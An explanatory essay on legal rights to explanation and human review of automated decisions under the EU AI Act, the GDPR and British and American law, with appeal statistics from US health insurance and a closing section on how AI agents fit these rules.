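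The original Article 4 required organisations to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). They now have to take measures to "support the development" of it. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Legislators made the change to spare smaller companies the burden. An employer can now probably comply by offering suitable training, even if some staff learn little from it.

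It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. Sozialministerium (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave August 2, 2026 as the start date for the right, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* still gives that date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) confirms that the delay affects only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III. Someone refused a job today could argue that the Act already lists hiring systems as high-risk, but the employer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

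The employer could also rely on the amended transitional rules, under which the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts deployers of today's systems from the duties to explain and to oversee. A hiring program sold in November 2027 could stay exempt as long as its design didn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

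Preparations are also behind schedule. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, covering how providers manage quality. People can complain to a national authority if they think someone has broken the Act, but by the summer only a few countries had notified the Commission of their official contact point.

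### Decisions that a computer makes alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and currently does more for people. Article 22 prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the National Law Review, a company may still make such decisions if the person consents or a contract requires it, among other exceptions. When the company relies on consent or a contract, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

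The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender a score for her. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

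Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out the three conditions the Court of Justice applied: there must be a decision about an individual, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Only the first was really in dispute. The German court had found that a poor credit score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise borrowers would face a gap in their legal protection, since the credit agency would not be making a decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

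Article 22 can therefore still apply when a human makes the final decision but nearly always follows the computer. The judgment doesn't define "strongly", and a lender that weighs the score against payslips and an interview may well be outside the rule. The case also involved two organisations, so it doesn't settle whether the rule applies when a company's staff approve the output of its own system. Guidelines from European data protection authorities are stricter on this point. They require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and token involvement isn't enough.

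The second judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), established what explanation people are entitled to. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The credit agency refused to explain the rating, citing trade secrets. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European federation of consumer groups, reports that the Court recognised a genuine right to an explanation. The agency had to describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data.

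The Court ruled that neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is a sufficient answer, because an ordinary person could not use either. It suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

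Suppose the agency wrote, "You have had three addresses in two years. With one address, you would have passed." The woman can see, without knowing statistics, that two of the addresses belong to someone with a similar name. This kind of explanation works because it gives her something she can check. It would help much less if the data were correct but the agency's model gave too much weight to moving house, because somebody would have to compare many customers to find that out.

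Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so BEUC concludes that it does not apply when the GDPR's right to an explanation is available. A piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, similarly argues that the new right may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the older one. The new right should matter most where a person actually makes the decision with AI's help, since Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover those cases. BEUC wants deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons whenever they refuse.

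The GDPR may also change. The European Commission has proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. In August 2026, Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the proposal.

### Britain and the United States

Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions came into force in February 2026, generally allows organisations to make significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement" unless the decisions use sensitive data, such as health records. When they do so, they must inform people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. If a British insurer used software to refuse cover for the woman's household, and the refusal counted as significant, she could insist that a person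 review it. Under the old rule, the insurer would first have needed a legal ground for leaving the decision to software.

The United States has no general federal equivalent, although lenders must give people they turn down the specific reasons. State rules vary:

- **Minnesota:** since July 2025, people can question the result of automated profiling behind a significant decision, learn the reason, see the data, and have the decision reconsidered if the data were wrong. The law exempts banks and insurers.
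- **California, health care:** since January 2025, only a licensed clinician can refuse care as medically unnecessary in the health plans that the state regulates.
- **California, privacy:** from January 2027, companies that use automated systems for significant decisions must give notice and, with exceptions, let people opt out. A human reviewer takes a system outside the rules only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

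The last rule is unusual because it makes the reviewer's knowledge part of the legal test.

### Whether human oversight can do what these laws expect

In a 2022 paper published before the AI Act was final, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some prohibited decisions by computer alone, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that all three approaches assume people can judge an algorithm's output and correct its errors. He argued that research mostly shows they can't, even with explanations or training, and that they may add biases of their own.

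His second criticism is that an oversight rule that doesn't work can shield a questionable algorithm from scrutiny. This benefits both the company selling the algorithm and the agency using it.

Green proposes a two-stage process that makes institutions responsible instead of individual overseers. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that any human oversight it relies on works in practice. Then the public could review the justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it before the agency could use the system. Under such a rule, Australia's government would have had to test averaged income against real payslips before Robodebt sent out letters, and Poland's would have had to find out whether clerks could recognise a wrong category.

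His evidence counts more against routine checks of an algorithm's output than against reviews that somebody has requested. Officials doing routine checks see a long series of mostly unremarkable cases and often have no information that the computer lacks. A person who requests a review believes there is a mistake and may have a payslip to prove it. The cases people complain about are also more likely to contain errors, and by the earlier formula a reviewer does the most good where there are many errors to correct. When people caught up in Robodebt obtained a proper review, their debts often shrank or disappeared.

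A right to challenge automated decisions can also be defended on grounds that don't depend on accuracy. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), defend it partly on grounds of dignity. On this view, someone who loses a benefit should be able to put their case to somebody who has to answer it, even if the decision stands. The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that this requires a human decision, and suggests in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people better. Human reviewers can also be careless or prejudiced, so a hearing respects the person only if the reviewer is prepared to change the result.

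Green's proposal is reasonably compatible with individual review, because complaints can provide evidence about the whole system. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to require that a model be retrained. But reviewing individual cases can't replace oversight of the whole system. Australia's department could have kept correcting the debts of people who complained while sending the same faulty calculation to everyone else.

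### How many people appeal

The best figures on how often people use a right to review come from American health insurance. These figures include all refusals, because insurers don't report which ones involved an algorithm. KFF, a health policy research organisation, has analysed two sets of 2023 data that insurers gave the federal government. One covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, and the other covers Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public scheme for older and disabled people.

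| | HealthCare.gov plans | Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| What the insurer refused | Claims for payment from providers in the plan's network | Requests to approve care in advance |
| Share refused | 19% | 6.4% |
| Share of refusals that people appealed | under 1% | 11.7% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 44% | 81.7%, fully or in part |

The large difference in appeals probably has several causes. Someone waiting for an operation has more reason to appeal than someone whose insurer refuses part of a bill after treatment, and their doctor will often handle the paperwork. Some refused bills also cost the patient nothing, and sometimes the hospital corrects an error and resubmits the claim.

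Reviews can change many decisions. Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 3.2 million requests, and patients and doctors won roughly 306,000 appeals. The 81.7% success rate covers only appealed refusals, and the rate for all refusals may differ because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Out of every 1,000 refusals, people appealed 117 and won about 96. Nobody reviewed the other 883, so the share of all refusals that a review would have changed could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%. If a review would have changed even one in ten of the refusals that nobody appealed, patients went without care or payment they could have won in about 280,000 cases.

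A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth shows how easily people can misread such figures. Patients' families allege that an algorithm the company used to predict how long people need care after leaving hospital has an error rate of 90%, because over 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions. If both figures are right, the reversal rate covers only about two patients in a thousand and is weak evidence about the rest. A reversal also doesn't prove that the algorithm or the insurer made an error, since the patient may have supplied a document that was missing the first time.

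Low use is also weak evidence that people are satisfied. In a 2023 KFF survey, only about four in ten insured adults knew that they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Others may know but be too ill or busy to appeal, or expect to lose. Low use does not show that the right is worthless either, because an insurer may be more careful if it expects appeals. But that incentive is weak if the insurer expects people to challenge fewer than one refusal in a hundred.

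There are no comparable figures for Article 22. The GDPR doesn't require companies to publish how many people ask for human intervention or how often it changes the result. A 2022 report for the Future of Privacy Forum by Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna drew on more than 70 court judgments, regulators' decisions and other documents about automated decisions across Europe. That is a small number for a law covering some 450 million people, but it leaves out requests that companies dealt with or ignored and that never reached an authority. People also can't use the right if they don't know that a computer made the decision, whereas the American patients at least received a notice of refusal.

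### Agents

These laws were written for systems that make or recommend decisions about people, and an AI agent acting for a user doesn't fit that pattern well. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, so Articles 14 and 26 will often not apply. They argue that the Act was designed on the assumption that a system has clear limits when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that it is obvious who is responsible for each duty. But an agent can choose new tools and steps as it works, and it may run on one company's model inside another company's product.

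They also think the oversight rules suit agents badly even where the rules apply, because people buy agents to act without supervision. It is easy to imagine a stop button that leaves a hiring program in a "safe state", but harder to say what that state would be for an agent that has cancelled one insurance policy and not yet bought the next.

If the woman renewing her car insurance lived in Dublin, the AI Act would give her little help with her own agent. She uses it privately, so she isn't a deployer, and no organisation has to assign a competent person to oversee it. Car insurance isn't on the Act's high-risk list. Article 22 of the GDPR might help her against an insurer whose software refused to cover her, but it was not designed for a poor choice her own agent made on her instructions. For that, she would have to rely on consumer and contract law.

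Agents also come between people and the notices they are legally entitled to. An insurer could send its explanation to the agent, which might summarise it badly or ignore it and move on to the next quote. But an agent could also find the deadline for an appeal, collect the documents and write the letter, which would help people who now give up. If many people did this, insurers would face far more appeals and might use AI to answer them, so a right to human review would depend on insurers employing enough people to read the appeals.
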